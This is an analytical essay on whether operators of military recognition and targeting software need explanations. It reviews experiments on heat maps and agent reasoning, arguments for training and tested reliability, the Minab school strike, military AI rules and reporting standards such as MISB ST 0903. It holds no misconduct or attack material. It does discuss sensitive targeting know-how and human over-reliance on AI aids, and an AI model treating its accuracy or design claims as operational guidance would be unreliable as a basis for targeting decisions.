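The expected figure is the number of groups minus one, multiplied by the number of measures. Each factor has three levels, so with six ratings the figure should be 2 × 6 = 12. A figure of 6 would be correct if the factor had only one degree of freedom.

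The other two statistics point the same way. In a test with one degree of freedom,

Wilks' lambda = 1 / (1 + λ) and Pillai's trace = λ / (1 + λ)

where λ compares the variation due to the effect with the variation left over. The two always add up to exactly 1, as they do in every row of the table. A comparison of three groups normally has two values of λ, and the sum is then greater than 1.

The software may have printed the test of the intercept, which checks whether the average ratings differ from zero. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 can't average zero, so this test would show a very large effect even if the groups didn't differ. That would explain why the last three rows are so similar, and how Pillai's trace could reach 0.8325 for the circles when Thomas describes the plots of the positive ratings as nearly identical. The tests with six ratings also appear to treat about 2,700 answers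 from about 150 people as independent. The printed significance values are therefore not evidence that heat maps or anything else in the study had an effect.

The remaining evidence is in the box plots, where people who saw heat maps gave slightly lower ratings on two of the three positive aspects and slightly higher ratings on all three negative aspects, including suspicion. Elsewhere, Thomas writes that heat maps reduced suspicion, which contradicts the box plots. Because a third of the matches were wrong, slightly lower reliance could be an improvement or a loss. Determining which would require comparing how much more often each group accepted right matches than wrong ones, but the tests cover match quality and type of help separately.

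People who could edit the outline trusted the system slightly more, and their plot shows a higher upper range for the ratio of harmful acceptance. If both differences are real, this group made worse use of the system despite trusting it more.

### What the mariners noticed

Thomas also interviewed five staff of MSubs, a company that builds and operates crewed and uncrewed submersibles. They had tried all three versions. They agreed that the heat maps showed something about the software, but also that the software used different features from the ones they would use. One said that "conspicuous features are different between the human and AI". Some appreciated seeing this difference, and others found it jarring.

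A mismatch of this kind makes the heat map harder to use as a check. If the network matches a stretch of skyline where a navigator would look for a lighthouse, the match may be reliable, but the navigator has no experience of how well that skyline identifies a place. The interviewees also found wrong matches easy to recognise because the two photographs looked clearly different, so the heat map added little in those cases.

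Four of the five participants thought the editable outline was worth using. The network that draws it classifies boats as land, because its designers built it to avoid obstacles. Participants could paint the boats out, and several reported better matches afterwards. One said that the effort of correcting the outline had raised their expectations of the result. Another doubted that a navigator on a moving vessel would have time to paint.

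The outline has two advantages over the heat map. It is an intermediate result that anyone can see is right or wrong, and correcting it changes what the software does next. The interviews suggest that this is useful, but they don't show how often the corrected search found the right place when the original would have failed.

### Reasons for calling a ship suspect

In an experiment at the University of Adelaide, Chan measured acceptance of correct results separately from rejection of wrong ones. The 27 participants, staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group with little or no experience of identifying ships, had to classify each vessel as friendly, neutral or suspect. A simulated agent made recommendations using an uncrewed aircraft's camera, radar and electronic emissions sensor. The screen also showed radar from the participant's own ship and the identity signals that vessels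 broadcast.

Each participant worked with three versions of the agent, in varying order. The first gave a recommendation and a coloured mark for each of three kinds of evidence: appearance, speed and course, and electronic emissions. Green meant no threat, yellow meant no information and red meant a possible threat. The second version added written reasons, and the third also added written predictions.

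In each session, 14 of the 20 recommendations that counted were right. The other six were wrong because the ship's radar or the identity signals contained information the agent didn't have.

| | Colours | Colours and reasons | Colours, reasons and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions overall | 83.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
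| Time to accept a right recommendation | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time to correct a wrong one | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

The overall row follows from the formula for correct decisions, with q = 0.7. The overall rate rises by about nine points, entirely because participants rejected fewer right recommendations. The changes in the second row are not statistically significant, and they are imprecise because each session had only six wrong recommendations. The 81.5% average in the last column is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the explanations could have helped or hurt somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

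Chan also reports that participants became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, using a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

Sensitivity is z(share of correct recommendations accepted) minus z(share of wrong recommendations accepted), where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. It rose from 1.99 with colours alone to 2.66 with everything shown. Participants accepted 14.2% of the agent's wrong recommendations with colours alone and 15.4% with everything shown, so they hadn't become better at catching its errors. Sensitivity rose because they accepted more of its correct recommendations.

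Trust in the agent's analysis rose from 4.76 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale, although its recommendations were right 70% of the time in every version. The increase wasn't unreasonable, because the agent always analysed its own sensor data correctly. Participants rated its ability to decide lower, and those ratings didn't rise significantly. Reported workload stayed about the same.

(The main tests are printed with 78 error degrees of freedom, where 27 people using three versions should give 26 × 2 = 52. The effect sizes fit 52, so this looks like a misprint and not a faulty analysis.)

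The agent's reasons could hardly have exposed its errors, because they accurately described the evidence it had used, and the information that made the recommendation wrong was elsewhere on the screen. Participants who read the reasons took about seven seconds longer to correct a mistake. Chan suggests that people may feel they need a stronger argument to overrule an agent that has given reasons. A short list of the sources the agent had not used might have been more helpful, but the experiment didn't include one.

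The experiment also had no version without an agent, so it shows what the explanations added to the recommendations, but not whether the recommendations were better than working alone.

### Other experiments on transparency

Researchers call a system transparent if operators can understand what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Chan reviews several earlier experiments, whose results varied. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin on automated target classification, defence personnel worked with no support, with the system's proposed label, or with the label and the reasoning behind it. Performance improved with more transparency, but decisions took longer and workload increased. The version with reasoning displayed far more information than the others, and participants said that more training would have helped them decide faster.

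Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that when people planned routes for several uncrewed vehicles, more transparency improved their decisions whether the agent was right or wrong, without adding to their workload or response time. Chan had expected the same in ship identification but found it only for right recommendations. The agent's reasoning may be easier to check in route planning because the operator can see the map, the vehicles and the goals. In the identification task, operators had to find a conflict with another sensor to check it.

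The effect of explanations also depends on how difficult the task is. In a 2014 experiment by Rovira and colleagues, participants had to reassign surveillance aircraft and other sensors at short notice. According to Chan, information on the context of the system's decisions improved performance when the task was demanding but made no difference otherwise. Perhaps people with time to spare could work out the context for themselves.

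Two later maritime studies, summarised by Jirak and colleagues, measured how well seafarers understood the situation. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) found that transparency could improve this understanding, but that the effect might depend on how complex the traffic was and how much of its reasoning the agent showed. Madsen and colleagues (2025) found that transparency didn't improve every level of understanding equally. For instance, an operator may notice more vessels without predicting their movements any better. Better understanding should help operators make decisions, but it is only an indirect measure of those decisions.

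*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas et al., 2024) concluded from a case study that explanations are not always necessary. Controllers, like mine hunters, are trained to read their own displays, so explanations may add less.

### Radar operators who wanted a number

Operators asked for more information about ATR results long before neural networks. In *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense*, Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998) surveyed four crew members of the E-8C, a US ground-surveillance radar aircraft. The ATR software searched radar images for mobile missile launchers, drew coloured boxes around them and added labels such as "TEL UP", meaning a launcher with its missile raised.

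All four rated the labels, boxes and colours as good for their awareness of the situation and gave the software's confidence level the highest possible score for importance. Three asked to see the confidence level next to the label. One wanted something simple, "like 60, 70, 80%", and expected to need it for targeting decisions.

The software already displayed a probability in an optional window. Of the three operators who rated the window's effect on their workload, two said it increased their workload somewhat and one saw no change. The operators wanted to see the probability, but apparently not in another window. Three of the four also wanted the whole ATR function moved into their normal display, partly because they lost sight of the wider picture while using the separate tool.

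Riegler and colleagues surveyed opinions and drew on an engineer's observations during an 11-hour flight. They didn't measure whether the software helped anyone find more launchers or make fewer mistakes. The "percent certainty" that one operator asked for would have to be calibrated to be of much use.

Later experiments provide some evidence that such figures affect decisions. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that people using a combat identification aid trusted it more appropriately and performed better when they knew how reliable it was. Riveiro and colleagues (2014) found that operators who saw the uncertainty in the data made fewer attempts at a final identification, without extra time or workload. Chan, who reviews both studies, reports that these operators were also more likely to choose "suspect". That choice is cautious for their own ship, but it can put a wrongly labelled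 fishing boat at risk.

### When an explanation exposes a mistake

Training alone doesn't account for the differences between these studies. Heat maps didn't help the mine hunters, but reasoning helped the defence personnel in Helldin's experiment. The people in the Adelaide experiment were new to the task and still benefited when the agent was right. Trained operators have more ways to check a result, so an explanation has to offer something they couldn't easily find themselves.

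The error rate of the aid has a clearer effect. In the Adelaide experiment, adding reasons to the colours raised acceptance of right recommendations by 9.8 points and lowered correction of wrong ones by 6.8. Taking both changes at face value, the reasons produce more correct decisions as long as

q × 9.8 > (1 − q) × 6.8

which holds when the agent is right more than about 41% of the time. Most systems in service should pass that test easily. But the formula counts every mistake equally. If accepting a wrong label does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the agent would have to be right about 78% of the time before the reasons did more good than harm. The Adelaide agent, at 70%, would fall short.

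These figures also assume that people behave the same way at every error rate, which is unlikely. Chan chose 70% partly because a very reliable agent may encourage people to rely on it too much. An operator who sees one wrong result in 50 may stop looking for errors, and the correction rate could then be far below the roughly 80% in the experiment. Thomas suggests that future studies of shoreline matching show right and wrong matches in the proportions the system actually produces.

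Time pressure could change the result in either direction. It makes a ready-made reason more valuable, as in Rovira's demanding tasks, but leaves less time to question it. The Adelaide participants were told to be quick and accurate, but they could still spend half a minute on a vessel. Someone with five seconds might accept the recommendation after reading only the first line of the reasons.

An explanation can help people catch errors only if it tends to look different when the result is wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 matches are right, and the heat map falls on a distinctive landmark in 90% of the right matches and 85% of the wrong ones. When an operator sees a map on a landmark, the chance that the match is right is

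(70 × 0.90) / (70 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.85) ≈ 71%

The operator has learned almost nothing, however clear the map is. If the map highlighted a landmark in only 30% of wrong matches, the same calculation would give an 87.5% chance that the match is correct. A map that missed every landmark would then lower that chance to 25%, which is a good reason to reject the match.

Engineers can measure these shares on labelled test images before they recruit any operators. Shrack and colleagues did something similar for PAIR-X and found that, in most of their image collections, its lines were more consistent for correct matches than for wrong ones. PAIR-X would be a better candidate for a trial with operators than a heat map that looks the same for correct and wrong matches. The trial would still be necessary because operators may not notice the difference or know what it means.

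## Do operators need explanations?

A trial can measure whether explanations improve operators' decisions on average. It can't settle whether a person who has to answer for a decision should have one. The argument that operators need explanations has four premises:

1. The operator is answerable for acting on a result or passing it on.
2. Anyone answerable for a decision must be able to check its basis.
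3. A bare label, such as "warship, 91%", does not allow this.
4. An explanation does.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but each is open to dispute.

### Five principles for the whaler

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB make a version of this argument in their white paper. They drew five principles from civilian guidelines and from US, NATO and British work on military AI, then applied each to the submarine scenario.

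| Principle | What it requires | In the submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The user can understand the result and the process behind it, and investigators can review both afterwards | Confidence figures, heat maps and a log of clicks |
| Proportionality | The user weighs the threat against the risks of the response, within the law and the mission's rules on using force | The officer dives and does not attack |
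| Governability | The user can override any result or switch the system off | The officer can reject the label "military" |
| Responsibility | The user makes the final decision and answers for it, and engineers answer for their methods | The officer decides what the vessel is |
| Reliability | The system works well in defined uses and reports when its result is uncertain | A warning appears because neither label is clearly ahead |

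The principles depend on one another. Governability requires traceability because a user who doesn't understand a result can't tell when to override it. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB conclude that the responsibility therefore lies with the user.

That conclusion is hasty. Suppose an unfaithful heat map had led the officer to mistake a warship for a whaler. The officer could have overridden the software at any moment but would have had no reason to. Blaming the officer alone would be unfair, and the white paper gives no rule for dividing the blame between the user and the engineers.

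Another scenario in the white paper raises a different doubt about explanations. An airborne camera picks up a group of people approaching a military camp. The software can't determine whether they are playing or running. It lists the features that contributed most to its prediction, and reports that the people are too far away and that it needs more information. The officer points a second camera at them and sees children playing. The list of features did little to help the officer. The message about distance was useful because it showed that the first camera's images weren't enough to identify what the people were doing.

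### The case for training instead

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly help people who design AI systems or investigate their faults. Wood does not oppose explanations, but thinks users in the field need something else.

Part of the argument is that many weapons need no explanation. An anti-radiation missile flies towards anything that emits signals like a radar station's. Its operator has to know when it will work and when it won't, but can learn this in training without knowing how the missile processes the signal.

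Software that recognises images is harder to predict. If it runs without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. Engineers could try to explain its behaviour in advance, but they would have to list every angle, temperature and kind of light that might matter.

If a person does supervise the software, a poor explanation can mislead them. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that compares two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same. A fuller explanation might expose such a fault, but it would take longer to read and might require an operator trained in computer science.

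Wood instead proposes human-machine teaming, in which people and machines train together until the people can predict what the machine will do. He compares this to a soldier working with a combat dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain the dog's motives better but predict its behaviour less well. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog, Buddy, sniffs. When Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it, the sniffing is a bit faster and more frantic, but this description doesn't help a stranger who doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

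Wood also expects explanations to do harm. Commanders may believe that anyone who has trained on one system can use another, or that a user who reads the explanations carefully needs little training. Explainability could then become a formality to complete before deployment.

Wood cites no experiment in which this happened. The experiments with operators don't test it, because the predicted harm is to training budgets and staffing, which a laboratory study holds fixed. The warning about institutions is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it so far.

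Wood's main historical example is less clear than he suggests. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames failures of teaming and communication, and argues that a more explainable combat system would not have addressed these failures. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. It also concluded that the signal identifying the aircraft as military had probably come from another aircraft, at the airport. A display that showed where the signal came from might have prompted someone to question the identification. That would have been a very simple explanation of the result, and it would have helped the team to work together.

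### Objections to the premises

In reconnaissance, the operator often passes a label on to somebody else, who decides what to do about it. This seems to weaken the first premise, but the operator may still be the last person who has the picture and can check the label, even if a commander answers for the decision.

The second premise is too strong, because past experience can substitute for an explanation. A captain who can't check the inside of the compass still answers for running aground, and dog handlers answer for their dogs.

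But a handler can learn from experience only if the dog's behaviour stays roughly the same and the handler finds out when the dog was wrong. Recognition software often doesn't meet these conditions. An update can change a network overnight, and analysts often don't find out which labels were wrong, so they could work with a classifier for years and still not know which of its labels to doubt. Exercises with recorded missions and known answers could provide this feedback, but someone would have to prepare new ones after every major update, so Wood's alternative to explanation would also take a lot of work.

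One objection to the third premise is that operators seldom receive a label alone. The submarine officer also had the picture and might have spotted the harpoon by zooming in, without a heat map. Checking the picture works for one vessel in clear view, but much less well for 40 contacts on a busy horizon or for a radar image that even a trained person finds hard to read.

The fourth premise has the most evidence against it. Heat maps didn't help the French mine hunters classify better, and in the Adelaide experiment the agent's reasons were accurate even when its recommendation was wrong. Defenders can reply that these results count only against particular kinds of explanation. An operator can also use information about a result's limits that requires no insight into the network, such as the age of the reference photograph or the lack of reference images from the current angle.

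The argument therefore shows that operators need some way to check what the contact is, which is less than it is usually taken to show. An explanation of the software's calculation is one way, but a second sensor or a newer image may be better.

### No time to check

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university.

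The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn argued that a person who approves a strike may have no real control over it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She told a commission that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. In many cases, she said, the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

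If she is right, adding an explanation could make matters worse, because it takes the operator time to read. In the Adelaide experiment, people who saw written reasons took about 33 seconds to correct a wrong recommendation. At that speed, one person could check about 109 results an hour. If the software produced 400 an hour, the operator could either spend nine seconds on each or check about a quarter of them properly and accept the rest unread.

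The objection applies to any check, including a look through a second camera, so it supports slowing the flow of results or adding staff as much as it supports leaving out explanations. It is also weaker in much of reconnaissance. The officer in the submarine had time to zoom in, and an analyst who maps a minefield or counts ships in a satellite image may have hours. Time is shortest when a recognition result leads directly to a strike.

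### Relying on tests

A third view is that operators don't need to know why the software gave a result if they know how often it is right in similar conditions. Engineers might establish, for example, that a system identifies a vessel's type correctly 95% of the time in daylight, within five kilometres and in a calm sea. An officer could rely on this figure without an explanation, much as people rely on a thermometer.

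This view has advantages. Engineers can measure accuracy directly, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure the faithfulness of a heat map. The operator also needs extra time only to check that the stated conditions apply.

The conditions have to be narrow enough, though. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, put the accuracy of Maven, the US military's AI programme for targeting, at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Suppose a quarter of the images were taken in such conditions and the accuracy for them was 30%. For the remaining images, it would then have been

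(0.60 − 0.25 × 0.30) / 0.75 = 70%

An operator who knew only the overall figure would have trusted the software too little in clear weather and far too much in fog. Maven has changed since then, so these figures may not reflect its current accuracy.

For rare objects, there may be too few images to establish a useful figure. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent test images of a type, its true error rate for that type could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

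1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 images this limit is 1%, but with ten images it is 26%. A navy might well have only ten good pictures of a new foreign frigate. If several of them show the same ship on the same day, they provide even less evidence.

There are no test images for a new type of object. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out more generally that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside the conditions of their training data. The whaler belonged to none of the 20 known classes, so the officer could not have predicted from accuracy figures for those classes what the software would do with it. The heat map did help in the scenario, because the officer could recognise the harpoon.

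An enemy can also make old test results useless by changing how its equipment looks. A Ukrainian quoted by Air Force Times said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged.

Tests of the software alone may measure the wrong thing. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the whole system, including the data, operators, chain of command and pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of images may do much worse when people have seconds to judge thousands of results.

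Tested reliability can therefore replace explanations for common objects in familiar conditions, where many test images exist. It cannot do so for rare, new or disguised objects, which are often what reconnaissance is meant to find. The evidence that explanations help is also weakest for these objects. Karus and colleagues, for instance, scored their heat maps only on ships that the classifier had labelled correctly.

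### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules gives an operator a clear right to an explanation of each result. Most are policies, which a government or alliance can change without passing a law.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department AI principles (2020) | Department policy | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods and data that others can audit | The department, when it develops and deploys AI |
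| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Order within the department | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force | Those who develop, approve and use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| NATO principle of explainability and traceability (2021, kept in the 2024 strategy) | Political commitment | AI applications are appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review procedures | NATO and its member states |
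| UK JSP 936 (November 2024) | Mandatory instruction within defence | The relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs | Ministry of Defence staff, and suppliers through their contracts |
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 57 (1977) | Treaty, binding on its parties | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | Those who plan or decide on an attack |

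The traceability principle that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 refers to "relevant personnel". These can include operators, but the department decides who is relevant and how much they have to understand. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB instead summarise the principle as a demand that "technical experts" understand the system, a phrase from an advisory board's 2019 proposal. That wording would support Wood's view that explanations are for engineers.

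Directive 3000.09 also calls for controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive governs weapons, and it may not cover software that only names vessels for a reconnaissance report. SIPRI (2025), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that both autonomous weapons and targeting software that only advises people affect the human role in targeting decisions. The directive's protection is also limited because the executive can waive or revise such directives without asking Congress, as a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) points out.

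JSP 936 comes closest to addressing whether operators need explanations, because it mentions the system's outputs. The principle behind it, which the UK published in 2022, also requires designers to build in a way to understand those outputs. But an output can be "appropriately understood" by someone who knows only the system's error rate and limits.

The treaty is the only legally binding text in the table. It doesn't mention explanations, but it requires attackers to verify the target by all feasible means. Using an explanation may be part of that duty if it can show that a label is wrong, but an explanation that looks the same for right and wrong labels doesn't help verify the target. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view, arguing that the unpredictability of opaque systems and the "black-box problem" challenge the law of armed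 conflict as a whole.

The treaty duty also has limits. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although customary law also obliges it to take feasible precautions, as it accepts in its military manual. The detailed duty to verify covers attacks that may affect civilians on land. For fighting purely at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians, so this looser standard would apply to a submarine considering an attack on the whaler.

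Some members of Congress want stricter rules. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three of them introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Such independent evidence would catch errors that a perfectly faithful explanation would leave in place. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a separate House proposal to govern the AI systems that help plan strikes. A Senate committee has approved its own rules, but their path through the full Congress is uncertain, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

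### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The strike has become the main example in the American debate about AI and targeting, so readers need to separate what investigators have found from what people have inferred.

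The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October. A week earlier, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the inquiry would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Public information about its findings therefore comes from officials and other sources who spoke to journalists.

Their accounts agree that the targeting data were out of date. The imagery behind the strike was seven years old. The site had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the school building from the base between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to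 pick thousands of targets*.

AI's role is less clear. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven now combines radar, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. But in March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had cited sources who blamed people, and noted that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file.

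In September, Bloomberg reported that the investigators had found several contributing causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists them as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline makes a stronger claim than these findings support. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, describes the overreliance in more detail. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

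Three sources gave CNN a different account, summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored the alerts for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different people. Some staff may have bypassed warnings while others took the lack of a warning in Maven as a sign that the data were sound.

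The mistake these accounts describe is an old database entry that nobody corrected. None of them reports that image-recognition software examined the school and mistook it for a military building. A heat map would not have exposed the outdated entry, but the date of the imagery might have. A newer picture would have, since commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

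The case also suggests that an explanation can mislead an operator when its reasoning is sound but its data are outdated. In the white paper's third scenario, an AI assistant tells an operator that an armoured vehicle is not a valid target because it has stopped beside a school. The assistant needs a source that lists the building as a school. If the source still listed it as a "naval facility", the assistant could approve the attack by the same reasoning, and the operator could follow every step without finding a mistake. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB acknowledge that outdated external data could lead such an assistant to make inappropriate suggestions.

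Time pressure doesn't fully explain the failure either, because the school was in a fixed location and seven years passed between the last imagery and the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Militaries made similar errors long before they had AI like Maven. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence. According to TRT World, CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

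## What a report should contain

The date of an image takes about ten characters in a report, and a reader can use it without understanding any software. In Minab, the date might have exposed the outdated entry.

Space in a report is limited, so each item should help the reader settle something before acting on the result or passing it on. For a contact that software has recognised or matched, the reader needs answers to seven questions:

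1. What did the sensor record, when and where, and which sensor was it?
2. What does the system call the contact, and is it claiming a detection, a type or an individual?
3. What else could the contact be?
4. Which evidence would decide between the possibilities?
5. If the software matched the contact to a stored image, which image was it and how old is it?
6. Which version of the model produced the result?
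7. Has a person checked the result, and what did they look at?

A report should give the time, place and sensor so that the reader can find the object again and point another sensor at it. It should state the level of the claim so that nobody further up the chain reads "a tanker" as "the tanker seen on Monday". It should also give the alternative identifications and the evidence that separates them, so that the reader knows what to look for in the image. The age of a reference image can help explain why the ship now looks different, and an engineer needs the model version to know which test results apply.

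A report should include a heat map only if the map points to evidence that separates the alternatives, as the whaler's map did with the harpoon. A map that covers the whole ship doesn't help answer any of the questions.

### Messages between machines

Real messages often contain much less. The sample message in Navtech Radar's *ICD-001 Track Report*, from a road-monitoring radar, classifies an object as a "Large Vehicle" with a probability of 0.79 and sets the threat level to "Warning". It explains the warning by listing the numbers of two rules that the vehicle broke, but it gives no reason for the classification. It also omits the alternatives that make up the remaining 21%, which could include two cars driving close together.

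The US standard for reporting objects detected in video, MISB ST 0903, has room for more information. It comes from the Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB), which is now a focus group under a wider board at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), according to NGA's *GEOINT Media Standards Board (GMSB)*. GEOINT means geospatial intelligence, which includes satellite imagery and maps.

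*The standard exchange of motion indicators by image-based trackers* (Randall and Antonisse, 2011) describes the approach behind the format. The approach divides tracking software into five stages, from preparing the image to linking tracks into networks, and standardises what each stage passes to the next. Developers can then replace one algorithm without changing the others. The format carries the output of the motion-detection stage, so it was meant to be read by another program, which needs positions and times but no explanation of them.

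The format now covers much more than motion. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a list from a company that makes software for the format, includes tags for the time, the sensor and its field of view, and each contact's position, outline and colour. It also includes tags for the algorithm and for an image chip, which the sender can embed in the message or link to. Two more tags give the number of objects detected in the frame and the number reported. If these are 40 and 5, the operator knows that 35 detections are missing from the message.

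A message lists object classes with a confidence for each, so it can apparently name several types for one contact. Each class belongs to an ontology, a defined list of types and the relations between them. A reader who looked up the ontology used for the whaler might have noticed that it didn't include whaling boats. This check is incomplete, because an ontology can also contain types that the classifier never learned.

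ImpleoTV lists separate confidence values for the target, its track and each class. Software might report 98% confidence that it is following a real object and 60% confidence that the object is a patrol boat. If a display used the wrong tag, the operator would read "patrol boat, 98%".

The list has no tags for a reference image, its date or its similarity score, nor for the evidence behind a label or a check by a person. The numbering under each target skips 103, so the standard may have a part that ImpleoTV's software doesn't support. A sender could add the reference photograph or a heat map as a second image chip, but the receiving program would need a way to tell which picture was which.

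Software may also support only part of the standard. RidgeRun's *LibMISB*, a library for writing such messages, lists the contact's position, box, confidence and classes among its supported tags, but no image chip, algorithm or sensor. The company offers to add other tags on request. The missing chip matters most when the operator has no video. According to ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7*, the data can travel as a separate stream without imagery, and the chip may then be the only picture the operator gets.

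NATO's tracking standard, STANAG 4676, lets allied systems exchange tracks, which are records of an object's position over time. Its 150-page technical document (NATO, 2022) focuses first on situational awareness, with other uses to follow in phases. NATO also has a separate 192-page implementation guide.

An earlier edition of the technical document (NATO, 2014) includes notes on implementing a "lineage class", whose name suggests a record of the earlier tracks that a track came from. Such a record would help with the tankers off Port Said. If software loses a ship behind an island and joins its track to that of another ship on the far side, the result looks like one continuous voyage. If the record showed where the software joined the tracks, a reader would know which part to doubt.

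NATO's intelligence software also has a place for remarks. The NCI Agency runs NATO's communications and information systems, and the data model in its *INTEL-FS Spiral 2* (2023) includes a text field, "AnalystComment", for the implications of the information and other assessments. An analyst could write there that the foredeck was hidden or that the reference photograph was old. But the field is optional, and a program can't easily search free text for every match that relied on a photograph more than five years old.

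### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have rules for the written analysis that may follow from such messages. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), an October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of several that expressed confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how intelligence products express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) followed in 2007.

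The later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which has amended it since. It offers two sets of words for likelihood and ties both to percentages:

| Term | Alternative | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
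| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A classifier's figure needs to be calibrated for the waters where the system works before anyone translates it into one of these words. In the earlier example, the system's flags were right 95% of the time on test images but 27% of the time on patrol, so the wording would change from the top of "very likely" to "unlikely".

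In the directive, "confidence" means the analyst's trust in the basis for a judgement, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. A classifier's confidence is at best a likelihood. Suppose a classifier gives a calibrated 91% for "warship" from one blurred radar image. In the directive's terms, the contact is very likely a warship, but an analyst with no other source might have low confidence in that judgement. A commander who reads "91% confidence" could easily take it to mean that the evidence is strong. To avoid such confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

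Several of its other rules match the seven questions. Analysts should describe the age of their sources, possible deception and the technical side of collection. They should separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and name indicators that would change the judgement if detected. They should also explain any change from an earlier judgement. Such explanations would be especially useful for software, because an update can change a contact's label without new evidence.

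| What the reader needs | ST 0903, in ImpleoTV's list | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and sensor | Tags for all three | Describe the source and its collection |
| Level of the claim | Tags for the class, none for a ship's name | State judgements clearly and precisely |
| Alternatives | A series of classes with confidences | Identify and assess plausible ones |
| Deciding evidence | No tag | Name indicators that would change the judgement |
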